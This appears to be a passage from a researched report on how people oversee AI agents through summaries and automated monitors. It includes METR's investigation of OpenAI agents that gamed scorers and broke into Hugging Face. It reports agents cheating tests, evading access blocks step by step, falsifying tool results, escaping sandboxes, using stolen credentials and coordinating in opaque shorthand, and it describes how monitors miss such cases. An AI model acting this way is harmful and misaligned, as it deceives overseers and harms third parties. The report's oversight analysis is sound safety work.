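Some of that correlation could be an artefact, because both measures depend on the log. If the software puts a test command in the wrong category, the log will match both the plan and the report less well, and divergence and drift will rise together. The researchers also found that about a fifth of the planned steps their model extracted were not in the agent's text. They don't claim agents intend to mislead. A model might use its plan as an outline when it writes the report.

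### Why a summary must lose something

Even a report with no false claims has to leave things out if it is much shorter than the transcript. Suppose a team of agents produces a transcript of two million tokens and a model cuts it to 1,000. The reading time falls from about 105 hours to three minutes. At roughly one bit per character, the transcript contains about 9 million bits and the summary about 4,500. There are far fewer possible summaries than possible transcripts, so many different transcripts must lead to the same summary. Some of those transcripts may contain a serious problem while others don't, and the reader can't tell from the summary which kind they have.

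Information theory expresses what a summary Y reveals about a transcript X as their mutual information, the amount by which reading Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Now suppose someone writes a shorter summary Z from Y without looking at X. The data-processing inequality states that Z can't contain more information about the transcript than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly contain about X in two ways:

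I(X; Y) + I(X; Z|Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y|Z)

Since the writer of Z saw only Y, Z adds nothing about X for someone who already has Y, and I(X; Z|Y) is zero. The chain rule for mutual information then gives I(X; Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y|Z). The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y).

In the chair order, the searcher guessed the delivery charge but didn't say so in its message. If the leader sees only the message, it can't find that out. It could add "the delivery charge may be an estimate" as a precaution, but it would have to add the same warning to messages whose prices the searcher had looked up. The inequality no longer applies if the leader can open the searcher's transcript.

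The inequality limits what a text contains, but a tired reader may still learn more from one good page than from fifty pages of log. In the formula recall = c × a × d, a summary lowers c, the share of problems that leave a sign in the text. But it can raise a, the share of those signs that the reader reaches, and d, the share of the reached signs that the reader recognises.

### Three levels of summary

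Developers already summarise long transcripts in stages. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system in which the agents' raw messages run to millions of tokens. A model analyses several attempts at each task and writes a report on that task, and the system then combines these reports into one overview.

If three levels of summary each keep an important item with probability 0.9, the item reaches the reader with probability

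0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

Shortening two million tokens to 1,000 in three equal stages means cutting the text to about a thirteenth of its length each time, so keeping 90 per cent of the important items at each stage would be a good result. At that rate, each item has about a 73 per cent chance of reaching the final summary. If the transcript contains seven such items, and each is kept or lost independently, the chance that all seven reach the summary is 0.73⁷, or about 11 per cent.

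The calculation assumes that an item that survived one level is no more or less likely than any other to survive the next. In practice, some items are more conspicuous. Suppose every level keeps the more obvious half of the items, and keeps each of the others with probability 0.8. The average at a single level is still 0.9, but 76 per cent of the items now reach the reader instead of 73. Only 51 per cent of the less obvious items do, and an auditor probably needs those most. Survival can also fall below 73 per cent if one level removes the context that would have shown the next level why an item mattered.

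### What can be dropped depends on the question

An organiser who wants to know only what the chairs cost needs one number from the 60,000 tokens. One who wants to know whether anybody confirmed the price needs the words "I'll assume B does too" and could do without the total. Shannon's rate-distortion theory makes this precise. The rate is the number of bits a summary keeps, and the distortion is a score for how wrong the reader's conclusions are. The smallest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below D is

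R(D) = min I(X; X̂)

where X̂ is what the reader concludes about X, and the minimum is over all ways of summarising that meet the limit.

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 steps and each is faulty with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others. If distortion is the share of steps that the summary labels wrongly, then for D below p

R(D) = h(p) − h(D) bits per step, with h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

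If no errors are allowed, this comes to 0.081 bits per step, or 81 bits for the whole transcript. That is about as much information as a line of English, so a 1,000-token summary has ample room to identify every faulty step. Discarding 1,999 of every 2,000 tokens is therefore harmless if the summariser knows the question and can recognise the faults.

But once D reaches 0.01, the required rate falls to zero, because a summariser that always writes "every step was fine" labels 99 per cent of the steps correctly without reading any of them. If developers reward summaries for overall accuracy, they may get summaries that leave out the faults an auditor is looking for. To prevent this, developers would have to penalise a missed fault much more than a false alarm.

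The theory also explains why one summary can't serve every audit. People approving a purchase, looking for misconduct or reconstructing an incident have different questions, and investigators often learn what they need to ask only after the harm has happened. A summary written earlier for the buyer may not contain the answer.

### Broader conclusions than the original

Models also change the facts they include. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary could broaden a result: dropping a quantity, so that a result about 75 per cent of patients became one about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present; or turning a finding into a recommendation.

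Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek also broadened many conclusions, while the summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

The researchers also compared the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for a journal. The odds ratio was 4.85:

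odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of the models' summaries with a broad conclusion, and p₀ is the share of the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee's figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds, although they describe the models as nearly five times more likely to generalise. If 30 per cent of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, that ratio would put the models' share at about 68 per cent, a little over twice the experts'.

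These models date from March 2025 or earlier and developers have since replaced them, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A broad conclusion can also be correct, and the researchers did not judge whether the evidence supported it. Still, the same change of wording would matter in an agent's report. If an agent ran four tests that passed and wrote "the code works", it would be turning a specific past result into a general claim about the present, and a reader checking the summary for invented events would find none.

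### When the developer writes the summary

Customers of the largest AI companies see a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. Anthropic charges them for all the reasoning tokens, including those it doesn't show. It may refuse a request that tries to get the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written when GPT-5.5 was its main model, programmers receive a summary only if they ask for one, and some must first verify their organisation. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. In its sample response, reasoning made up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, so a customer who read only the answer would have seen 14 per cent of the output.

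The companies have given several reasons for not showing users their models' full reasoning. Anthropic's documentation mentions only preventing misuse. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model, cites user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. It argues that a chain of thought is informative only if the model can write it freely. If OpenAI trained the reasoning to follow its content policies or please users, the model might stop writing down what a monitor needs to see. But without that training, the reasoning may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users to read. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) applies the same argument to the models that anyone can download. It warns that their chains of thought may contain false or unsuitable content, and tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise them before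 showing them to users.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept two of the reasons for keeping raw chains of thought secret: competitors could train their own models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. They propose giving the raw text to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies. METR has already received raw chains of thought from developers for a pilot risk assessment. Davies and Bearman's proposal would allow some independent auditing, but ordinary customers would still depend on summaries. When OpenAI announced its policy of hiding the raw text, the programmer Willison objected to it from a customer's point of view in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

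Anthropic states that its summaries of Claude's reasoning preserve the key ideas. There is little independent evidence on this, because outsiders rarely have both the summary and the original. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that some of Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the originals. One covered only the formatting of the answer and none of the mathematics. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gave OpenAI models cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Under three different prompts, the reasoning summaries were empty in 50, 20 and 7 per cent of cases, although the models had used thousands of reasoning tokens.

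OpenAI said in 2024 that it tries to make up for hiding the reasoning by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested what answers leave out, using models whose full reasoning is public. The researchers gave the models misleading hints. When the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer didn't mention that influence in 55 per cent of cases. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figure was over 90 per cent. A summary of the reasoning might have included that acknowledgement, so this result shows only what a customer misses by reading the answer alone.

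How much a summary helps also depends on who reads it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Algaba and colleagues measured how much summaries and full traces improve predictions of whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the original question.

People may come to need summaries even when they have the originals. Davies and Bearman describe how an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original wording. Printing both lets readers compare them, but someone who can't follow the original has no good way to check the interpretation.

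### Keeping a way back to the transcript

A person can't read two million tokens to approve one piece of work, so they need a summary. What the summary leaves out matters less if the reader can trace it back to the transcript, because the data-processing inequality limits what they can learn only if they have the summary alone.

One way is to link each claim to the passage that supports it. In the last of the Microsoft studies, users caught no more wrong answers with these links than without them.

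Links might work better if they also showed where evidence is missing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions, which software can link to a tool call, from claims about outcomes, which need a link to the action that verified them. They suggest marking any outcome claim that has no such action in the log. This would have flagged "All tests pass", as long as the software could tell a text search from a test run. They did not build or test such a display.

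Readers could also have a model answer questions from the transcript, such as "Which command ran the tests?", including questions the summariser didn't foresee. *Agentic Harness Engineering* stores every message as a separate file that an agent can search with ordinary command-line tools and keeps the original traces so that other agents can check the claims in the reports. The readers in that system are agents, so its design doesn't show whether people would ask the right questions. The model's answers may also be wrong, since the agents that analysed 70,000 messages for METR in 2026 made mistakes.

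*ReasoningLens* (2026) turns a long chain of thought into a graph that the user can open one level at a time, while a team of agents looks for errors. Its developers report that it organises and checks the reasoning consistently when it runs on the best models. Those results don't show whether people who use it catch more errors.

A third possibility is to have several models summarise the same transcript independently. If each keeps an important item with probability 0.9 and their omissions are unrelated, the chance that at least one of three summaries contains it is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 per cent. If each model instead summarised the previous model's summary, the chance that the item reached the final one would be 73 per cent. The reader would have to read 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000, which takes about ten minutes, and could check the transcript where the summaries disagree.

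The figure of 99.9 per cent is too high if the models tend to miss the same items. If every model misses the same 10 per cent of the important items and keeps the rest, three summaries are no better than one. Models from the same developer may be especially likely to miss the same things, because they probably learn from similar data. To measure how much several summaries would help, an auditor could plant known problems in a transcript and count how many are missing from every summary.

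## OpenAI's automated monitor and the few cases people read

Unlike a summary, which gives people a short version of every transcript, a monitor sends them a few transcripts to examine closely and leaves most unread.

OpenAI first tested automated monitoring on a model in training. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4o checked the work of a reasoning model that had to edit programs until they passed a set of tests. The reasoning model sometimes cheated, for example by making the software skip the tests, and its chain of thought often made this explicit with phrases such as "Let's hack". GPT-4o caught far more of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions. A written plan to cheat is much easier to recognise than a deliberate flaw in 10,000 lines of code. In the formula recall = c × a × d, the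 chain of thought mainly raised c, the share of problems that leave a sign in the text.

### What the monitor reads and who receives the alerts

By March 2026, OpenAI was running a monitor on almost all the coding agents its employees use. These agents can access some of the company's internal systems and read the code behind its safeguards, and some can try to change those safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought and tool outputs. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules.

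The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends and gives suspicious ones a category and a severity level. The top level is for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Staff from OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team review the alerts. They see only the sessions that the monitor flags, which protects the privacy of employees whose sessions are not flagged.

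Because the review starts after the session ends, it can't stop an agent partway through. If an agent misused a password in the first minute of a six-hour session, the alert might arrive six and a half hours later. OpenAI said a shorter delay would make the monitor more useful for security, and the monitor might eventually check actions before agents carry them out. Anthropic's software already checks actions beforehand.

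Reading whole sessions can reveal problems that are missed when approving one command at a time. In one case the monitor found, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a forbidden piece of code in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to a permitted method. Reading one case can also improve many later sessions that nobody reads. OpenAI traced the agent's behaviour to its own instructions, which had encouraged it, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

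### One transcript in 10,000

In about five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of transcripts. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and, in real use, none at the highest level. People therefore received about one in 10,000 transcripts if the total was 10 million, or one in 30,000 if it was 30 million. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which employees try to provoke misconduct, so the number from ordinary work was smaller.

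If each transcript were 20,000 tokens long, the average for the three agents in the chair order, ten million of them would contain 200 billion tokens. Reading them all in five months would take about 12,000 people working full-time. Two people could read the 1,000 flagged transcripts in that time.

OpenAI's thousand alerts over five months average about 46 a week, close to the roughly 50 transcripts that reach a person each week at Anthropic. This may be a coincidence, since the two companies monitor different work and sort it differently. But a company chooses how serious a case must be before a person sees it, so the number of alerts may partly reflect how many its staff can handle.

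Less than 0.1 per cent of the coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly because it came from custom or local setups. For 10 million sessions, 0.1 per cent is 10,000, ten times the number of moderate alerts. There is no reason to assume that agents in unusual setups behave as well as the rest.

### Why employees' reports don't measure recall

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. It also found incidents that nobody had reported.

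But employees report only what they notice. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions and employees report the 20 most blatant cases. If the monitor flags those 20 and 30 of the other 80, it has caught every reported case and many new ones, but its recall is only 50 per cent. Misconduct that is obvious to a programmer is probably also obvious to a model, so the reported cases are an easier test than the unreported ones.

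Even if the reported cases were typical of all misconduct, ten would be too few to estimate the monitor's recall precisely. A monitor with a recall of 74 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all ten, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The absence of top-level alerts is equally hard to interpret without knowing the recall. If a monitor catches each case of scheming with probability R, independently of the others, the probability that k cases set off no alert is

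(1 − R)ᵏ

If R is 0.5 and there are five cases, the chance that the monitor would miss all of them is about 3 per cent. If R is 0.1, the chance is still about 5 per cent with 28 cases. If all the cases share a feature that the monitor doesn't recognise, it could miss any number of them.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misconduct the monitor misses in real traffic. It also ran a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. The researchers could measure recall in this test because they knew which changes contained sabotage, and the monitor performed perfectly. But OpenAI noted that the test is easier for the monitor than real work in several respects.

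### How false alarms fill the queue

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still send people mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company has 10 million transcripts, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones. It will flag 90 bad transcripts and about 10,000 good ones. If people spend ten minutes on each alert, reviewing them all will take about 1,700 hours, and fewer than one alert in 100 will be a bad transcript.

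The general formula for precision is

precision = Rp / [Rp + f(1 − p)]

where R is the monitor's recall, p the fraction of transcripts that are bad and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the fraction of good transcripts that the monitor flags. With R = 0.9, p = 0.00001 and f = 0.001, precision is 0.9 per cent.

| False-alarm rate | Alerts | Precision | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% | 16,700 |
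| 0.1% | 10,100 | 0.9% | 1,700 |
| 0.0091% | 1,000 | 9% | 170 |
| 0.0009% | 180 | 50% | 30 |

To produce 1,000 alerts in this example, the monitor can wrongly flag only 910 of the good transcripts, or about one in 11,000. OpenAI's monitor must be at least roughly that selective. Even if all of its moderate alerts were false, 1,000 out of more than 10 million transcripts would be a false-alarm rate below 0.01 per cent. A monitor that needs strong evidence to raise an alert will usually miss more of the subtle cases, but the published figures don't show how many OpenAI's monitor missed.

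In ten minutes, a reviewer reading 19,000 tokens an hour can read only about 3,200, so the monitor has to flag the right passage. The reviewer must then recognise the problem. At a precision of 0.9 per cent, real cases are about as rare as the tools in Wolfe's rarest condition. If reviewers also missed 30 per cent of the real cases, they would recognise 63 of the 90, and the system's overall recall would fall from 90 to 63 per cent.

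Developers can cut false alarms by monitoring in stages. Suppose a first stage that uses little compute catches 95 per cent of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. A more thorough second stage checks only the flagged transcripts and, of those, keeps 95 per cent of the bad ones and 1 per cent of the good ones. Together the stages catch about 90 per cent of the bad transcripts and wrongly flag 0.01 per cent of the good ones, as long as the second stage doesn't tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. The second stage checks about 100,000 transcripts, but people receive only about 1,100.

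### Wider coverage after July 2026

OpenAI's nearly complete coverage in March applied to coding sessions. In July, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident began in cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI's misalignment monitors were switched off, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) extended compulsory monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards.) For the more powerful GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors all use of tools. It estimates that this automated monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

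The company also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity, and the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the company is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page.

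Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, whereas a user who is unsure about a permission prompt can approve it anyway. But the rule leaves little time to read. One person can read about 9,500 tokens in half an hour, less than half of a 20,000-token transcript, so responders depend heavily on what the software selects and how it describes the case.

By late October, the system had four layers. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal numbers, rather than its text, for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag also goes to the next layer, as a check on what they miss. Internal coding sessions and the reinforcement learning of the most advanced models go straight to the second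 layer.

In OpenAI's automated monitor, a model reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For the coding sessions and advanced training runs, it does so at the end of every turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory, so OpenAI no longer has to wait for a long session to finish before checking it. If the model finds something suspicious, a second agent investigates. It can read the first agent's full history and run code to test the evidence. One version of this investigating agent looks for incidents that need someone to intervene, such as an escape from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain an agent. Another looks for behaviour that researchers should study.

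Diario TI describes a fourth layer for sensitive work, which compares the transcript with network records and other logs before deciding whether to alert a person. These records can reveal an error in the agent's log, like the one in the pizza order, even when the agent's reasoning contains no sign of it.

OpenAI has also tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI ran the test itself, no independent validation has appeared, and the company had expanded the monitors after studying the same incident.

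A real case in September is better evidence, because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. A model in training reached the live internet through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. The case shows that monitors can flag an incident and a person can start reviewing it quickly, but one success can't establish what share of such incidents the monitors catch.

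OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists more systematic ways to look for failures: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, red-teaming, and audits of current internal traffic. The audits could be the most informative if they include transcripts the monitors did not flag, because they could then find misconduct that no employee had reported and no tester had thought of.

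OpenAI now also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that this may interrupt legitimate work, especially for long-running agents. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. If a programmer is calling the model from their own software, the task stops. A customer can therefore lose work to a false alarm that would take an OpenAI employee only a few minutes to deal with. Asking the user to review an action also leaves the decision to someone who may approve it without reading it.

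OpenAI also uses alerts to measure how well its models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which refers to the later model GPT-6.2, describes tracking misalignment flags during reinforcement learning to spot new kinds of misconduct and decide how to proceed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

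Flags can fall because a model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more. If one model misbehaves 40 times and the monitor catches half of the incidents, it raises 20 flags. Ten flags for the next model could mean 20 incidents with half caught, or 40 incidents with a quarter caught. The monitor could miss more because models can sometimes evade monitors. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol, but researchers would have to measure the monitor's recall separately for each model to learn how much of the fall in flags is due to better behavior.

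## METR's investigation of 70,000 messages between OpenAI agents

OpenAI had switched off its misalignment monitors for the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so people had to work out afterwards what its agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to do this from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

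On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, and many of the agents assigned to those programs looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and worked together to fool the software that scored them. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about the scoring, and on 11 July they broke in. About 700 agents took part. Many stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators never learned, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the others were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

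### A million entries and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July and gave the copy to the investigators. It contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them pieces of files that agents had split up to send. Software matched more than a million pieces to about 6,000 files, which left about 63,000 messages containing questions, results and shared information. The messages that agents used to coordinate their work and the logs that their scripts posted automatically bring the total to about 70,000.

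The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts, each with its raw chain of thought. OpenAI kept their exact lengths secret, but most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

The published figures allow only a rough estimate of the reading time. If the average message is 60 tokens, the 63,000 messages contain 3.8 million tokens. If the average transcript is a million tokens, which is probably too low, the transcripts contain 1.3 billion. The table uses the reading rate of 19,000 tokens an hour and a working year of 2,000 hours. Its last row covers the analyses that models wrote for the investigators, at an assumed 500 words a page.

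| Material | Amount | Assumed length | Time for one person to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 63,000 | 60 tokens each | 200 hours |
| Transcripts | 1,300 | 1 million tokens each | 68,000 hours, or 34 working years |
| Models' analyses | 1,000 pages | 500 words each | 35 hours |

If the three investigators had each read for 12 hours a day on all six days, they would have had 216 hours in total, enough to read either every message once or four transcripts. They therefore could not have read much more than 0.3 per cent of the transcripts, and the share would have been lower if the average transcript was longer than a million tokens.

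The estimate of 200 hours to read the messages is probably too low, because people read shorthand more slowly than prose. It also leaves out the files. Software decoded about 4,500 of them, mostly compressed archives, but the investigators opened or ran far fewer.

### Reading at 400 million tokens a minute

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed other agents. At first, the filters that stop Sol from helping with cyberattacks interfered with the analysis, because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then supplied a version without those filters. Anyone who uses a commercial model to investigate a hacking incident could have the same problem, and an outsider might not get an exemption.

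OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit on how much text the models could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. It would take nearly 1.3 million people to read 400 million tokens in a minute. At the third visit's limit, a model could process 1.3 billion tokens in a little over three minutes. If the average transcript was five million tokens long, it would need about 16 minutes.

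Wijk and colleagues eventually ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack, deceiving people or considering whether to alert them. Sol went through each transcript one context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) at a time. It listed the most relevant entries in each, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the transcripts they came from, and wrote a report for the investigators.

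The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript for all the searches and follow-up work.

The agents wrote a great deal about what they were doing. The investigators had models check samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought that the behaviour was not what OpenAI had intended. Much of the misconduct therefore left a sign in the text, so c was fairly high in the formula recall = c × a × d. It was harder to get those signs to a person who could understand them.

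### Messages that made sense only with the transcripts

Reading only the messages would have been a tempting shortcut, because they were about 340 times shorter than the transcripts under the assumptions above. But many meant little on their own. The first message on the board was:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The message can be understood by reading the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The agent had to exploit a flaw numbered ARV010841 in a program whose name began with "PhaseOne". It had found that no other part of the program used, or "consumed", the faulty code's output, so it concluded that the task was impossible and asked for ideas. Agents prefixed their messages with "zz".

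Wijk and colleagues thought other agents would also struggle to understand such a message by itself. Yet agents often seemed to grasp very terse messages immediately. The investigators suggest that copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks share so much context that they can leave most of it out. If so, agents that work closely together could drift into a style that suits them but is nearly useless to an outside reader, without intending to hide anything.

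The shorthand misled the investigators too. For most of the investigation they thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of some large joint project, until they learned on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one agent throughout. Someone relying on the messages alone could easily have miscounted the members of a team or misidentified who gave an order.

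To recover the context, the investigators connected messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. For each context window, Sol picked out up to five important messages the agent had written and up to ten it had read and acted on, and summarised what they meant at that point. This produced a database of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board contained, probably because Sol counted some messages twice and included others that agents had tried and failed to post. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by the kind of work they concerned. The investigators used the results to graph how the agents' activity changed from hour to hour, but they built the database so late that they never checked how much context Terra had been given.

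The chains of thought could be hard to follow as well. The investigators published paraphrases of some passages and marked the parts where they were unsure what the agent meant.

### What people read

Wijk and colleagues read many of the messages themselves, and passages from many of the transcripts, but they don't say how many of either. Models picked most of the passages, the investigators chose some at random, and OpenAI's researchers pointed out others. The investigators also interviewed nine of those researchers.

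The models' analyses came to well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, one person would need about 35 hours to read a thousand pages, or a sixth of the 216 hours that three people could have worked in six 12-hour days. The investigators also had to write instructions for the models, request data, conduct interviews and draft their findings. They found the analyses hard to understand, and the most important results were often not prominent.

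As a result, some of the analysis went largely unread. The investigators had little time for the results of the searches for large joint projects and for team structures. They also made little use of the final search for attempts to evade security checks, relying instead on examples from an earlier version that covered only 285 transcripts. They quickly read the results of a fourth search, for attacks the agents had made on anyone else on the way to Hugging Face.

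Sol had therefore read every transcript for signs of these behaviours, but people had not read much of what it found. If something important appeared on page 40 of the reports on joint projects, nobody may have read it. More computing power would have made this worse by producing more pages to read.

The investigators could work with the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices. They added several anecdotes to the report after leaving, when they could no longer check the transcripts. In one, an agent appears to decide to ruin its own chances to help the others. The investigators note in a footnote that the model that supplied this anecdote did not make clear whether the agent went through with it.

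### Mistakes and borrowed points of view

The models made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look through the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

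The searches also missed some falsified tool results, which appeared in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. An early search for deception did not reveal them. A later search did, but it still missed several cases, including one in the transcript of the agent that started the board. The search for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. None of those agents alerted anyone.

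Some results also depended heavily on definitions. One classifier found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tricking the scorer. The reviewers in the Verizon case similarly disagreed about what counted as relevant.

Wijk and colleagues were also concerned because Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change sound harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh because the attacking agent had approval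 from the "board", which was made up of the other agents taking part in the attack.

A second opinion from the same model is a weak check because it can share the first opinion's bias. The investigators worry that Sol's choice of anecdotes made the agents seem more honest, or their teamwork more impressive, than they really were.

Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. Its copies had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and the investigators thought reading about this might make Sol more inclined to side with the agents. They noticed no case in which Sol lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. This matters most for their finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, as opposed to automated checks, because that finding rests largely on searches Sol ran. People can't rule out missed examples by reading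 only the passages Sol selected. Wijk and colleagues say stronger examples could exist, especially if there were only a few.

The investigators could test the models' work much better where it had a right answer. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so a model estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators hid about 139,000 of these clock readings one at a time and compared each with the estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, which closely matched the estimates. The test is less informative about stretches where agents seldom saw a clock, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Still, the investigators know roughly how far to trust these times, but not how far to trust Sol's judgement about whether an agent was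 being deceptive.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

A thorough search of the transcripts would still mislead if many of the agents involved were missing from the set. To check this, Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and had an agent look for the author of each. The agent found the exact action that produced 93 of them. It found the likely author of another six but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had a gap. It could not trace the remaining message.

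The sample can show how complete the set is likely to be. If the transcripts covered the authors of a fraction p of all messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 out of 100 would be

P = p¹⁰⁰ + 100 p⁹⁹(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, this is about 4 per cent, so the investigators could be fairly confident that their agents had written more than 95 per cent of the messages. They estimate that, because of the gaps, the transcripts contain only a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board.

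An earlier version of the same test had indicated that the investigators were missing most of the activity. During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for some messages whose authors it had failed to recognise, OpenAI concluded that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

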